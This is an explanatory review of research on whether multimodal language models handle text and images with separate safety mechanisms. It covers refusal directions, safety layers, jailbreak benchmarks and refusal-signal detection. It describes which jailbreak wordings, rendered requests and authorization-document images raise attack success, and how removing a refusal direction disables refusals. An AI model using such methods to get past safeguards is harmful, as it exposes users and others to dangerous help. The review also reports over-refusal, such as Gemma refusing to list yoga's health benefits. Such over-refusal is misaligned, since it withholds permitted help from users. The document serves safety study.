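# Whether multimodal language models process inputs in layers with separate safety mechanisms

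## The claim, and what would show it to be true

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that accepts images, audio or video as well as text. Developers train most publicly released MLLMs to refuse harmful requests, but the training often fails when the harmful part of a request is in an image. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, observe that an MLLM can comply with a request delivered through an image even though the language model inside it would refuse the same content in writing.

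Some accounts attribute this gap to the structure of the network. They hold that text, images and other inputs pass through distinct processing layers, each with its own safety mechanism, so the mechanism for text could be strong while the one for images is weak or missing. If they are right, a fairly obvious repair would be to find the weak mechanism and train it. The claim is hard to assess as a whole because "layer" has several meanings in this field and different parts of the claim need different evidence.

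### How a model handles a typed request and a photographed one

Most work on the internals of MLLMs concerns vision-language models (VLMs), which take only text and images. A typical VLM has an image encoder that turns a picture into numerical features, a small module called a projector that converts those features into vectors a language model can take as input, and the language model itself, which generates the reply. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open model that joined an existing image encoder (CLIP) to an existing chat model (Vicuna) with a single trainable matrix. If Z is the set of image features and W is the matrix, the language model receives H = WZ, a sequence of vectors with the same dimension as its word vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, still treats LLaVA as the minimal template.

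Qwen3-VL, a more recent open-weight family, has the same three parts. Its projector compresses each 2 × 2 block of image features into a single vector, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Its language model is a stack of transformer layers, which are repeated blocks of computation. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) reports 28 layers for the 2-billion-parameter version and 36 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

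Suppose someone asks a model for help forging a prescription. The software splits the request into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each, and passes the vectors through 36 layers in order. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector and then transforms the result. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole request. The model uses that hidden state to compute the first word of its reply. If the most likely word is "Sorry", a refusal usually follows. Most studies of refusal therefore measure hidden states at the last token.

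Now suppose the same person uploads a photograph of a prescription pad and types "How do I make one of these?" The encoder cuts the photograph into patches and runs them through its own transformer layers. The projector turns the result into vectors, often hundreds of them. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL places these vectors in the language model's context just as it does the vectors for words. From that point, the photograph and the typed question go through the same layers with the same weights, and the reply again comes from the last token.

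Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers, a technique called DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three versions. The original adds sharper crops of the image, with up to four times as many tokens as the first view; Qwen adds features from other encoder depths on the same grid; and the Granite models add a mixture of features from other encoder depths and resampled final features. In all three, part of the image arrives after the text has gone through some layers, so text at layer 2 and image at layer 2 are not quite equivalent. Video complicates the comparison further because Qwen3-VL puts a written timestamp before each group of frames, which makes its video input partly text.

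It also matters whether the parts were trained together. To build an adapted model, developers attach an encoder to a language model that has already finished training, perhaps including safety training. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) defines a natively multimodal model as one trained on all input types from the start, without a pretrained language model or encoder. A native model can still contain an image encoder, a design the paper calls late fusion. In early fusion, image patches enter the main network through little more than a linear map.

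In practice the labels are used more loosely. In the safety-neuron study, Li and colleagues class six of their ten VLMs as adapted and four as natively multimodal, and put Qwen3-VL among the adapted ones. Yet the Qwen team trained only the projector for the first 67 billion tokens, then trained the whole network on roughly 2.1 trillion more over three further stages of pre-training. The original language model therefore went through a good deal of multimodal training after acquiring whatever safety behaviour it had.

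One result in Shukor and colleagues does look like separate processing inside the language model. Some of their models use a mixture of experts, in which a learned router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks. The experts specialised by input type without anyone assigning them, most clearly in the early and last layers, so separate weights for text and images can develop after the projector. However, the experiment did not examine safety, and its models had at most 4 billion active parameters.

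### Four things called a layer

| What "layer" means | Example | What "its own safety mechanism" would then mean |
|---|---|---|
| A component | The image encoder | A defence inside the encoder, besides any in the language model |
| A transformer layer | Layer 12 of 36 | Computation at a certain depth that separates harmful from harmless requests |
| An input channel | Text, image, audio | A defence that works for one type of input only |
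| A filter | A classifier that screens uploads | A separate program around the model |

The last meaning comes from the security engineering term "layered defences". *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) groups the defences of text-only chat models into three layers: safety training at the core, guidance such as system prompts around it, and input and output filters on the outside. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a toolbox for testing multimodal defences, covers a similar range, from input processing and external guards to intervention during generation and fine-tuning of the model.

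The claim that multimodal models process inputs in layers with separate safety mechanisms can sound convincing because "layer" has three meanings here. It can mean the encoder that processes images. It can mean a transformer layer in a language model, where researchers have located a band of "safety layers" that matters most for telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It can also mean one of the defences that developers put around their products, some of which work on the image and some on the text.

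The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises, though each is true or has decent evidence behind it, because the word "layer" changes meaning at each step. The safety layers are in the language model, which both image vectors and word vectors pass through, so they appear to be a candidate for a *shared* mechanism. A filter runs outside the network, and an operator can switch it off without changing any weights. The encoder outputs only vectors, so any refusal in words has to come from the language model. An encoder might still produce features that make refusal more likely later in the network, but showing this takes an experiment, because the existence of an encoder is not evidence for it.

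### Three claims in one

With the ambiguity removed, the claim comes to this:

1. Safety is concentrated at certain depths, so that a limited band of transformer layers does most of the work.
2. Different input types use different safety components.
3. Those components work independently, so that damage to one leaves the other in working order.

Evidence for the first is not evidence for the other two. A language model could do all its harm detection between layers 10 and 15 in the same way for every kind of input. The second also doesn't imply the third, because different mechanisms can depend on the same component. If a smoke detector in the kitchen and a heat detector in the garage are wired to one bell, neither is any use when the bell breaks.

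No published paper appears to state all three together, and the full claim seems to combine narrower ones. The closest wording is "disjointed security architectures across modalities", from Li, Yao and colleagues' *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025). They argue that fine-tuning a VLM on harmful images creates visual safeguards that are independent of the model's existing textual ones. Their argument concerns the result of one training method, and they use it to motivate their own alternative without setting out to test it. Their alternative assumes that text and images can share a safety mechanism. They train small additions to the input that make the language model's existing text-safety layers, previously largely inactive for harmful images, respond to those images as well.

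By contrast, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes the foundation of these systems as the mapping of different inputs into one shared representation space. People sometimes repeat the claim of separate safety mechanisms as settled, but as recently as August 2026, the safety-neuron study by Li and colleagues treated it as an open question whether a VLM uses the same neurons for visual harm as for text or a separate visual mechanism. They believe they are the first to compare the two at the level of neurons.

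### The text-only studies behind it

The idea that safety mechanisms sit at particular layers comes from research on text-only language models, most of it from the summer of 2024.

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed a three-stage account in which early layers recognize malicious prompts using what the model learned in pre-training, middle layers add an association learned in safety training, and late layers form the refusal. They trained deliberately weak classifiers on the last token's hidden states at each layer, in five open model families, to tell malicious prompts from normal ones. Accuracy was near chance before the first layer, approached 80% after it, and passed 95% within a few more. It was about as high for base models, which have had no safety training, as for chat models. When they converted the middle-layer hidden states directly into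 words, chat models produced terms with a positive tone for normal prompts and a negative tone for malicious ones, but base models did not. In the last layers, these terms turned into the opening words of an answer or a refusal. Jailbreaks (attempts to get round safety training) also succeeded less often on models with more consistent middle-layer words, with a correlation of −0.81 between consistency and attack success, though across only seven models.

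The evidence for early recognition needs some caution, because the malicious prompts came from published benchmarks while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so a classifier might have picked up differences in style or topic. The chance-level result before the first layer doesn't rule this out, though Zhou and colleagues cite it as a sign that their classifiers could not simply overfit. In a chat format, the last token belongs to the template and is identical for every prompt, so before the first layer it contains no differences between prompts for a classifier to use, whatever the data.

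In the same month, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which influenced much of the later work. They compared average hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions in 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, and in each model they found a single direction that controlled refusal. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

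Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction mediates refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two other findings. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, and showed that a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. This second finding is important for multimodal models because text and images could have separate routes to the representation of harmfulness but share the route from there to refusal.

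Li, Yao and colleagues introduced the term "safety layers" in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024). They fed pairs of prompts to four chat models and measured, at every layer, the angle between the two hidden states at the last token. In the first few layers, a normal and a malicious prompt were no further apart than two normal prompts. Somewhere in the middle, the normal-malicious pairs became further apart than the normal pairs, and this difference grew before levelling off. To locate the boundaries of this band, they multiplied the weights of different ranges of layers by a constant and counted how many of 721 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts the model refused. In Llama-2-7b-chat, increasing the weights of layers 6 to 14 by 15% raised the count from 169 to 297, more than any neighbouring range did. For Phi-3-mini, the band was layers 11 to 15. They divide the model's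 layers into three successive stages, which are preliminary processing of the sentence, detection of malicious intent, and semantic analysis.

The count measures false alarms. A range of layers that maximises over-refusal is certainly involved in refusing, but this doesn't show that the model tells harmful from harmless there. Li and colleagues have a second line of evidence, from fine-tuning models on ordinary data. When they froze the safety layers, the share of harmful questions that the models would answer rose by about 3.5 percentage points on average, compared with 25.5 when they let all the weights change. Freezing other layers gave no such protection.

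The two depth studies also contradict each other. Zhou and colleagues find a harm signal in the early layers and in base models. Li and colleagues find none in the early layers, and none at any depth in the three base models they checked. The results probably differ because the methods do. Li and colleagues measure the angle between two whole hidden states, which reflects thousands of dimensions at once and barely changes with a small component related to harm. Zhou and colleagues train a classifier to find exactly that component. Li and colleagues concede that their measure loses information. If this explanation is right, safety layers are where the difference between harmful and harmless inputs becomes large, but the difference starts earlier.

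These two studies and the one on the refusal direction used no images. They support the first of the three claims, but only for text, and provide no evidence on the other two.

### What probes, ablation and steering can establish

A probe, such as those used by Zhou and colleagues, is a simple classifier that reads a property from hidden states. Its success shows that information about the property is present at that depth, but not that the model uses it. Li and colleagues therefore use probes only as a first screen in their neuron study, and they label each example by whether the model refused it, so that the probe can't succeed just by recognising pictures of weapons. A probe's failure is not conclusive either. In *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026), hidden states for the two kinds of response overlapped heavily in Phi-3-Vision and were well separated in Qwen3-VL, yet refusal depended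 causally on refusal-related activations in both models.

Ablation means disabling a component to see what behaviour changes. If refusals disappear, the component was necessary for them, at least under the conditions of the test. Ablation commonly misleads in two ways. First, it can break something general, since setting an activation to zero can put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. Li and colleagues instead set each neuron to its average value on safe requests and compare the effect with that of 300 control neurons. Second, other parts of the network may compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair, so that an important component appears to do nothing. To counter this, they disable what they found in the previous round and search again, for three rounds in all.

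Steering does the opposite. The experimenter pushes hidden states along a chosen direction while the model runs. If the model then refuses, the push was sufficient to cause the refusal, though it may not be the usual cause. Suppose a push at layer 12 makes a VLM refuse a harmful photograph it would otherwise have answered. The later layers can then evidently produce refusals when an image is present, but the model lacks something to trigger them without the push.

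Researchers also compare the refusal directions measured for text, images and audio. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) argues that if each input type had its own refusal mechanism, these directions would have no particular reason to line up. That is a fair prediction, but matching directions are weaker evidence of a single mechanism. Separate detectors that trigger the same refusal process would also give matching directions if the measurement were taken close to that shared process.

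### A double dissociation, with invented numbers

The strongest ordinary evidence for separate mechanisms is a double dissociation, a pattern that neuropsychologists look for in patients with brain damage. In a multimodal model, disabling one part would impair only the refusal of harmful text, and disabling another part would impair only the refusal of harmful images. The figures in both tables below are made up to show the reasoning.

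If there were two mechanisms, the results might look like this:

| Invented figures | Harmful text refused | Harmful images refused | Harmless image questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing disabled | 92% | 70% | 80% |
| Part A disabled | 24% | 69% | 80% |
| Part B disabled | 91% | 15% | 79% |
| Random parts of equal size disabled | 91% | 70% | 79% |

If a single mechanism served both kinds of input, and A and B were both pieces of it, they might look like this:

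| Invented figures | Harmful text refused | Harmful images refused | Harmless image questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing disabled | 92% | 70% | 80% |
| Part A disabled | 26% | 18% | 80% |
| Part B disabled | 47% | 34% | 79% |
| Random parts of equal size disabled | 91% | 70% | 79% |

In the two-mechanism table, disabling A lowers text refusal by 68 points and image refusal by 1, while disabling B lowers text refusal by 1 point and image refusal by 55. In the shared table, disabling either one lowers both. The random row is a control for the possibility that damage of any kind lowers refusal. The right-hand column is needed because a model that can't recognise what is in a photograph will also stop refusing harmful photographs. If disabling B had reduced correct answers from 80% to 30%, the most likely explanation would be that B helps the model recognise things, and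 B might have no role in safety.

The test needs both halves of the pattern because a single shared mechanism could produce one of them. For example, one mechanism might trigger a refusal whenever a danger signal exceeds 5, with harmful text producing a signal of 10 and harmful images only 6. Damage that takes 3 off every signal would leave text at 7, which is still refused, and images at 3, which are now answered. The experimenter would seem to have damaged a separate visual safety mechanism when none exists. This shared mechanism can't easily produce the opposite result, in which the model stops refusing harmful text but still refuses harmful images.

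An intermediate result is also possible. Suppose disabling A lowered both refusal rates to about 20%, while disabling B lowered only the image rate. This would fit a network in which B detects harm in images and passes the result to A, which handles text without B. The second claim would then hold, because the input types would use partly different components, but the third would fail, because those components would not be independent.

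Even a clean double dissociation doesn't rule out a shared part. If a smoke detector and a heat detector ring the same bell, disabling each detector in turn gives exactly the results in the two-mechanism table, although both depend on the bell. A VLM must have a shared part of this kind, because every refusal in words comes out of the same final layers of the same language model. Its safety mechanisms therefore can't be independent all the way from input to output. An experiment can still find separation earlier, in whatever identifies a request as harmful before the model starts to write.

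## Refusals when text and image are varied separately

The easiest way to look for separate safety mechanisms is to present harmful content in different forms and count the refusals, without altering the network. Ordinary safety benchmarks are of little use for this because they usually pair a harmful image with a harmful question. If someone uploads a picture of a forged passport and types a request for help making one, a refusal could be a response to the picture, the words or both.

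*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety declines once images are involved. The leading text models score above 0.77 on average, and the leading multimodal models between 0.65 and 0.71. But the two averages come from different tests, and fewer than half of the multimodal models also appear in the text ranking. Two of the text tests, HaluEval and MedHallu, measure whether a model makes things up, not whether it refuses. The lower multimodal scores could reflect harder tests just as well as weaker defences.

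### Three questions and eight image conditions

As part of their safety-neuron study, Li and colleagues built a benchmark called VISAFE-EVAL that changes one input while holding the other fixed. They took 1,873 harmful requests from two older benchmarks, discarded nearly half for quality, and kept the 472 that at least eight of their ten VLMs refused as plain text. They combined each request with three kinds of typed question:

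- **Harmful:** the request itself.
- **Harmless:** an unrelated everyday question that models almost always answer.
- **Neutral:** an instruction to list the steps of whatever activity the image shows.

Each question came with no image, a white rectangle, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful image matching the request, or the request written out as an image in one of three styles. There were 24 combinations per request and about 11,300 tests per model. GPT-4o labelled each reply as a refusal or not.

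With the harmful question, most models refused whatever the image was. These are the refusal rates for seven of the ten, in per cent:

| Model | No image | Blank image | Harmless photo | Harmful image | Rendered request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 76.9 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 99.3 | 95.6 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 95.3 |
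| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 91.5 | 81.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 77.3 | 67.8 | 67.8 |

Refusal rates in the "No image" column are high partly because Li and colleagues selected requests that models refused in plain text. They should therefore expect some decline in any other condition, even if images had no effect. The results also provide little evidence about requests that are borderline in plain text.

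Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% without an image to 76.9% with a harmful one, and in about half of the replies that changed, it mentioned the image before complying. Qwen3-VL-2B, by contrast, refused more often with any image. Even a white rectangle raised its refusal rate by ten points, and since the rectangle is harmless, the increase can't have come from detecting visual harm.

For that reason, the fairest comparison for a harmful image is a harmless photo. The harmful image lowered refusal in nine of the ten models and made no difference in Gemma-4-31B. Most of the drops were small, but refusal fell by 14 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 9.5 points in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. However, the two images differ in more than harm, because the harmful image is about the same subject as the question and the harmless photo is random.

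The other two questions are more interesting because the typed words are innocent:

| Model | Harmless question, no image | Harmless question, harmless photo | Harmless question, harmful image | Harmless question, rendered request | Neutral question, harmful image | Neutral question, rendered request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.5 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 32.1 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.1 | 37.1 | 41.6 | 59.9 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
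| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1 | 8.8 | 24.8 | 54.5 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 10.6 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 3.0 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 19.4 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.8 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 32.1 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

Nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time when the harmless question was paired with harmful images. A model with excellent visual safety would also have a low refusal rate here, because it should give someone a bread recipe even if they attach a picture of a gun. Li and colleagues themselves count these refusals as over-refusal. They therefore go too far when they take the low rate as a sign that the safety mechanism responds only to the text and ignores the image.

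Many of these refusals also seem to have little to do with harm. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 18.6% of harmless questions when the image was harmful and 18.4% when it was an ordinary photograph. Gemma-4-31B refused slightly more often with the ordinary photograph. Only some of the Qwen models refused noticeably more often with harmful images. The difference was clearest for Qwen3-VL-32B, which refused 24.8% of the time with a harmful image and 8.8% with an ordinary one.

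The neutral question is the best test of the three because the whole request is then in the image. All ten models refused the request rendered as text in an image more often than the harmful image, with InternVL3.5-8B refusing 89.2% and 57.8% of the time, respectively. Both kinds of image go through the same encoder, so a defence that is weak for all images can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues suggest that the models read the words in the image, which then trigger the same safety behaviour as typed words.

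That is plausible, but a written request is also more explicit than a picture. "How do I forge a prescription?" has one meaning, whereas a photograph of a prescription pad could come from a pharmacist. Separating the effect of the image from the effect of ambiguity would require a written description of each scene, which VISAFE-EVAL does not include.

Li and colleagues also give no refusal rates for the neutral question with harmless photographs, so some of the 57.8% might be refusals that InternVL3.5-8B would also have made for a picture of people in a park. The instructions for the judge, GPT-4o, define compliance as providing substantive harmful content and count a generic non-answer as refusal. They don't make clear how to label a reply that mistakes the scene for something innocent and lists innocent steps.

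Even so, four of the ten models refused 88% to 94% of harmful images paired with the neutral question. Unless they also refuse nearly everything else in that format, they respond to harmful images quite well.

### Wording, context and carrier

A larger benchmark, *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), independently varied more factors: the harmful request (272 requests), the wording around it (six styles), the subject of the accompanying image (five kinds) and the carrier (whether the instruction was typed or rendered as an image). It tested each of 16 models on all 16,320 combinations. GPT-5 scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a successful attack.

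They therefore report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A low ASR can mean that the model refused or just that it gave a poor answer. All six styles of wording are known ways of getting round safety training, so the results apply to models under attack, whereas the questions in VISAFE-EVAL are worded plainly.

Instructions rendered as images succeeded less often on average than typed ones, at 40.6% against 50.7%, whereas they should succeed more often if images had a weaker defence of their own. Models misread some of the rendered text, which explains part of the gap, but the figures were still 42.3% and 50.9% after Wang and colleagues excluded replies in which the model had misunderstood the request. The effect varied widely between models. Switching between text and image changed the attack success rate by 0.8 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B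 and by 50.5 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5.

Wording affected the attack success rate (ASR) far more than which of the five kinds of image was used. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the ASR varied by 90.8 points between the most and least successful wordings, and by 3.4 points between kinds of image. Wang and colleagues call wording the dominant factor, although in 14 of the 16 models the ASR varied more from one request to another. A range across 272 requests tends to be wider than a range across six wordings, so the two aren't really comparable.

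The comparison of image contexts is the most useful part for judging whether the safety mechanisms are separate. Without an image, the average attack success rate was 34.8%. Blank, noisy and nature images raised it by at most 2.2 points, so the presence of an image alone had little effect. Images of dangerous scenes related to the request raised it to 43.2%, and images of authorization documents raised it to 47.7%, the highest of any kind.

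This weakens the claim that images fail to reach whatever determines whether a model refuses. A document can make a model more compliant than a white rectangle would only if the model processes some of the document's meaning. In these cases, the image's content evidently influenced the decision, but it made the model less cautious. This effect may also help explain the drop in Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VISAFE-EVAL, where the harmful image was relevant to the question and the harmless one was not.

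### Harm that exists only in the combination

Sometimes an image and a text are harmless separately but worrying together. For example, a photograph of a rooftop with the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like" may suggest that someone is thinking of suicide. Separate detectors for text and images would miss this if nothing combined their results.

For *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) collected 8,187 pairs of real images and written queries. Human annotators labelled the image, the text and the pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. The researchers then asked models to assign the same labels. In the five models whose results they plot by type of pair, accuracy was around 90% when image, text and pair were all unsafe, but between 20% and 55% when the image and text were safe and the pair was unsafe. Guessing among three labels would give 33%.

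In 34% of the errors on pairs across the benchmark, the model had labelled both the image and the text correctly. Palaskar and colleagues conclude that models process the two inputs independently and combine them only superficially, which is close to the claim of separate mechanisms. But a single mechanism could fail in the same way. To connect a rooftop with a remark about falling, a model has to infer what someone intends, and it might fail to do so even if both were given as text, a comparison VLSU doesn't include.

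The pair labels also agreed more closely with the models' text-only labels than with their image-only labels. Palaskar and colleagues interpreted this as text dominating, which was true overall. But when the pair label was wrong, it agreed more with the image label (a Cohen's kappa of 0.37 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than with the text label (0.15). The benchmark's design also explains some of the agreement with text. A pair with clearly unsafe text is always unsafe, while an unsafe image can be part of an acceptable pair, such as a question about a historical atrocity.

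Palaskar and colleagues tested whether models could label harmful content, rather than whether they refused it. Several models did about equally well when shown only the image or only the text. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 66.3 for images and 66.7 for text. Gemini 1.5 did slightly better on images, though Qwen2.5-VL-32B did clearly worse on them. Models that recognise harmful images about as well as harmful text may still refuse the images less often, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the harm.

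The study tested actual refusals in only two models. When told to be harmless, Gemini 1.5 refused 90.8% of unsafe pairs and 62.4% of borderline ones. When told to be helpful, it refused 53.9% and 10.4%. This one-sentence instruction changed Gemini's refusal rates more than a harmful image changed any model's refusal rate on harmful questions in VISAFE-EVAL.

### When an image makes a model more cautious

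VISAFE-EVAL and VLSU both lack a text version of their visual scenes. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes one, and its results go against the idea that images are always the weak point. It contains three-turn conversations about everyday photographs, each in a safe and an unsafe version, along with text-only rewrites of them all. In some unsafe conversations the harmful purpose emerges gradually, while in others the user states it at the start and then asks innocent-sounding follow-up questions. GPT-5-mini rated replies to the unsafe conversations for safety awareness and replies to the safe ones for helpfulness.

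Liu and colleagues tested 15 models. The GPT and Claude models, Llama-3.2-90B and Qwen3-VL-32B were generally more safety-aware with the photograph than with the text version. Several, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also less helpful in the safe conversations, so some of the extra caution was indiscriminate. The weaker models showed no consistent pattern. LLaVA-1.6-7B was slightly more safety-aware with the image when the harm emerged gradually, but less safety-aware with it when the user had stated the harm at the start.

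The text versions aren't exact equivalents, because the rewriting replaced particular objects and places with general categories. For example, a question about which house in a photograph would be easiest to identify became one about what makes waterfront properties identifiable. A sensible person would probably also find the general question less suspicious. Some of the difference that Liu and colleagues attribute to seeing the image could come from that loss of detail.

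### Two explanations for the same refusals

The refusal rates that Li and colleagues report fit an explanation with two safety mechanisms, a strong one for words, whether typed or rendered as an image, and a weaker one for pictures. They fit equally well with a single mechanism that triggers a refusal when a danger signal passes a threshold, provided that typed requests produce a strong signal, rendered requests a slightly weaker one and pictures a much weaker one.

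Changing the inputs can rule out some simple versions of each explanation. If a text detector and an image detector could each trigger a refusal alone, adding a harmful image to a harmful question could never reduce refusals. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.9% of harmful questions with a harmless photo, and 62.1% of harmful images with the neutral question. If the two detectors worked independently, it should have refused about 97% of harmful questions paired with a harmful image (1 − 0.091 × 0.379), but it refused 76.9%. The image must have interfered with the refusal of the text, so if this model has two mechanisms, they aren't independent in this simple sense. A single detector that adds up danger from both sources would also have increased refusals, so the result rules out that version too.

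Another comparison looks more like evidence of separate mechanisms. Qwen3.5-9B and its thinking variant, which reasons at length before it answers, refused typed harmful requests at almost the same rate (99.6% and 98.5%). When given the neutral question with a harmful image, the ordinary version refused 93.4% of the time and the thinking version 50.8%. This is only half of a double dissociation, and a single mechanism that receives a weaker signal from pictures could also produce it. No VISAFE-EVAL result comes close to showing the other half, in which refusals of typed requests would fall while refusals of harmful images held steady. Li and colleagues investigated further by disabling neurons inside the models.

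A refusal from a closed model may not come from the model itself. Companies can place a guard, a separate classifier, before or after the model, and someone who sees only the final reply often can't tell whether the guard or the model refused. In MMJailBench, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ASRs of the 16 models, at 2.2% and 9.0%, but those figures describe the products and don't show how much the networks contributed. A guard that screened only uploaded images would look from outside like a separate visual safety mechanism in the model. It could also contribute to the extra caution that Liu and colleagues saw in the GPT and Claude models, but not to the caution they saw in Llama-3.2-90B and Qwen3-VL-32B, whose weights are public. All ten models in VISAFE-EVAL also have public weights, and Li and colleagues ran them directly, so the refusals in that benchmark came from the networks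 themselves.

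## Recordings of the network: when signs of refusal appear

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines, but not how it arrives at the refusal. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also record its hidden states and look for the layer at which a refusal starts to form. If the language model had a separate safety mechanism for images, its signs might appear in different layers from those for text. Researchers have found that the signs differ between images and text, but mostly in timing and strength.

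### Refusal words, layer by layer

After its last layer, a language model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to score how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. Researchers can apply the same matrix after an earlier layer, such as layer 5 or layer 20, to get a rough idea of what the model would write if it stopped there. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used this method to detect harmful requests before the model writes anything.

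They collected replies to harmful image-text prompts and picked out the most frequent refusal words. They then looked for more such words among the five highest-scoring ones at each layer, and repeated the search until few new ones turned up. The final list has 20 entries, including "sorry", "unfortunately", "illegal", "criminal" and "deadly". From it they made a vector r with one entry for every word in the vocabulary: 1 if the word is on the list, 0 if not. If h_l is the set of word scores that the last token's hidden state produces at layer l, the refusal signal at that layer is the cosine between the two vectors:

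F_l = (h_l · r) / (‖h_l‖ × ‖r‖)

Suppose the whole vocabulary were "sorry", "illegal", "sure" and "here", so that r = (1, 1, 0, 0). With invented scores of (1, 0, 2, 2) at layer 5, the numerator is 1 and the two lengths are 3 and 1.41, so F is 0.24. With invented scores of (4, 2, 2, 1) at layer 20, the numerator is 6 and the lengths are 5 and 1.41, so F is 0.85. The increase in F means that the model has moved towards refusing between layers 5 and 20.

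Many words on the list describe harm and have little to do with refusing. "Criminal" might score highly just because the conversation is about crime. F therefore mixes recognising harm with preparing to refuse, which may be separate inside the model.

To find the most useful layers, Jiang and colleagues ran six unsafe and six safe prompts, four in each set with an image, and subtracted the average safe signal from the average unsafe one. The difference grew in the middle layers and shrank towards the end. They kept the range of layers where it was larger than at the last layer, which was 16 to 29 of the 32 layers in LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B. Twelve prompts is a very small sample, and the two sets differ in much more than harm (one of the safe prompts asks which fruit is to the right of the plums). To judge a new request, the method adds up F over the chosen layers and flags the request if the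 total passes a threshold.

### A delay, mainly for indirect requests

Jiang and colleagues then plotted the signal for harmful requests phrased directly or indirectly, as jailbreaks, with and without a generated image. The signal for jailbreaks was weaker and peaked later, near the last layers, and later still with an image. Attacks also succeeded more often when the peak was late. Jiang and colleagues call this correlation strong but give no coefficient.

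Their explanation is that the model has to combine the image with the text before it can identify what the user wants, much as it has to interpret an indirectly worded request. This leaves fewer layers in which a refusal could form.

Images delayed the safety signal only for indirect requests, where it already appeared later. Direct requests gave a strong signal at every layer, with or without an image. Phrasing had a larger effect than the image did. This resembles the pattern in MMJailBench, where wording affected attack success much more than the kind of image did.

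The detection results don't show a generally weaker signal for images either. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | XSTest (text) | FigTxt (text) | MM-SafetyBench (images) | FigImg (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 |
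| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 |

LLaVA averaged 0.92 on the two text tests and 0.92 on the two image tests, and the other two models averaged slightly higher on images. However, the harmless examples differed in difficulty. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound alarming, while the image tests used general questions from MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary visual skills.

When Jiang and colleagues left layers 16 to 29 out of the score, detection of harmful requests rendered as images (FigImg) fell from 0.830 to 0.502, which is chance, and detection of the text versions fell from 0.925 to 0.630. This result is more relevant to the question of separate mechanisms because it shows that the readable signal for both kinds of input was concentrated in the same layers. If the language model had a separate visual mechanism elsewhere, it was not detectable in the refusal words. But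 the range covers 14 layers, enough to contain two separate mechanisms.

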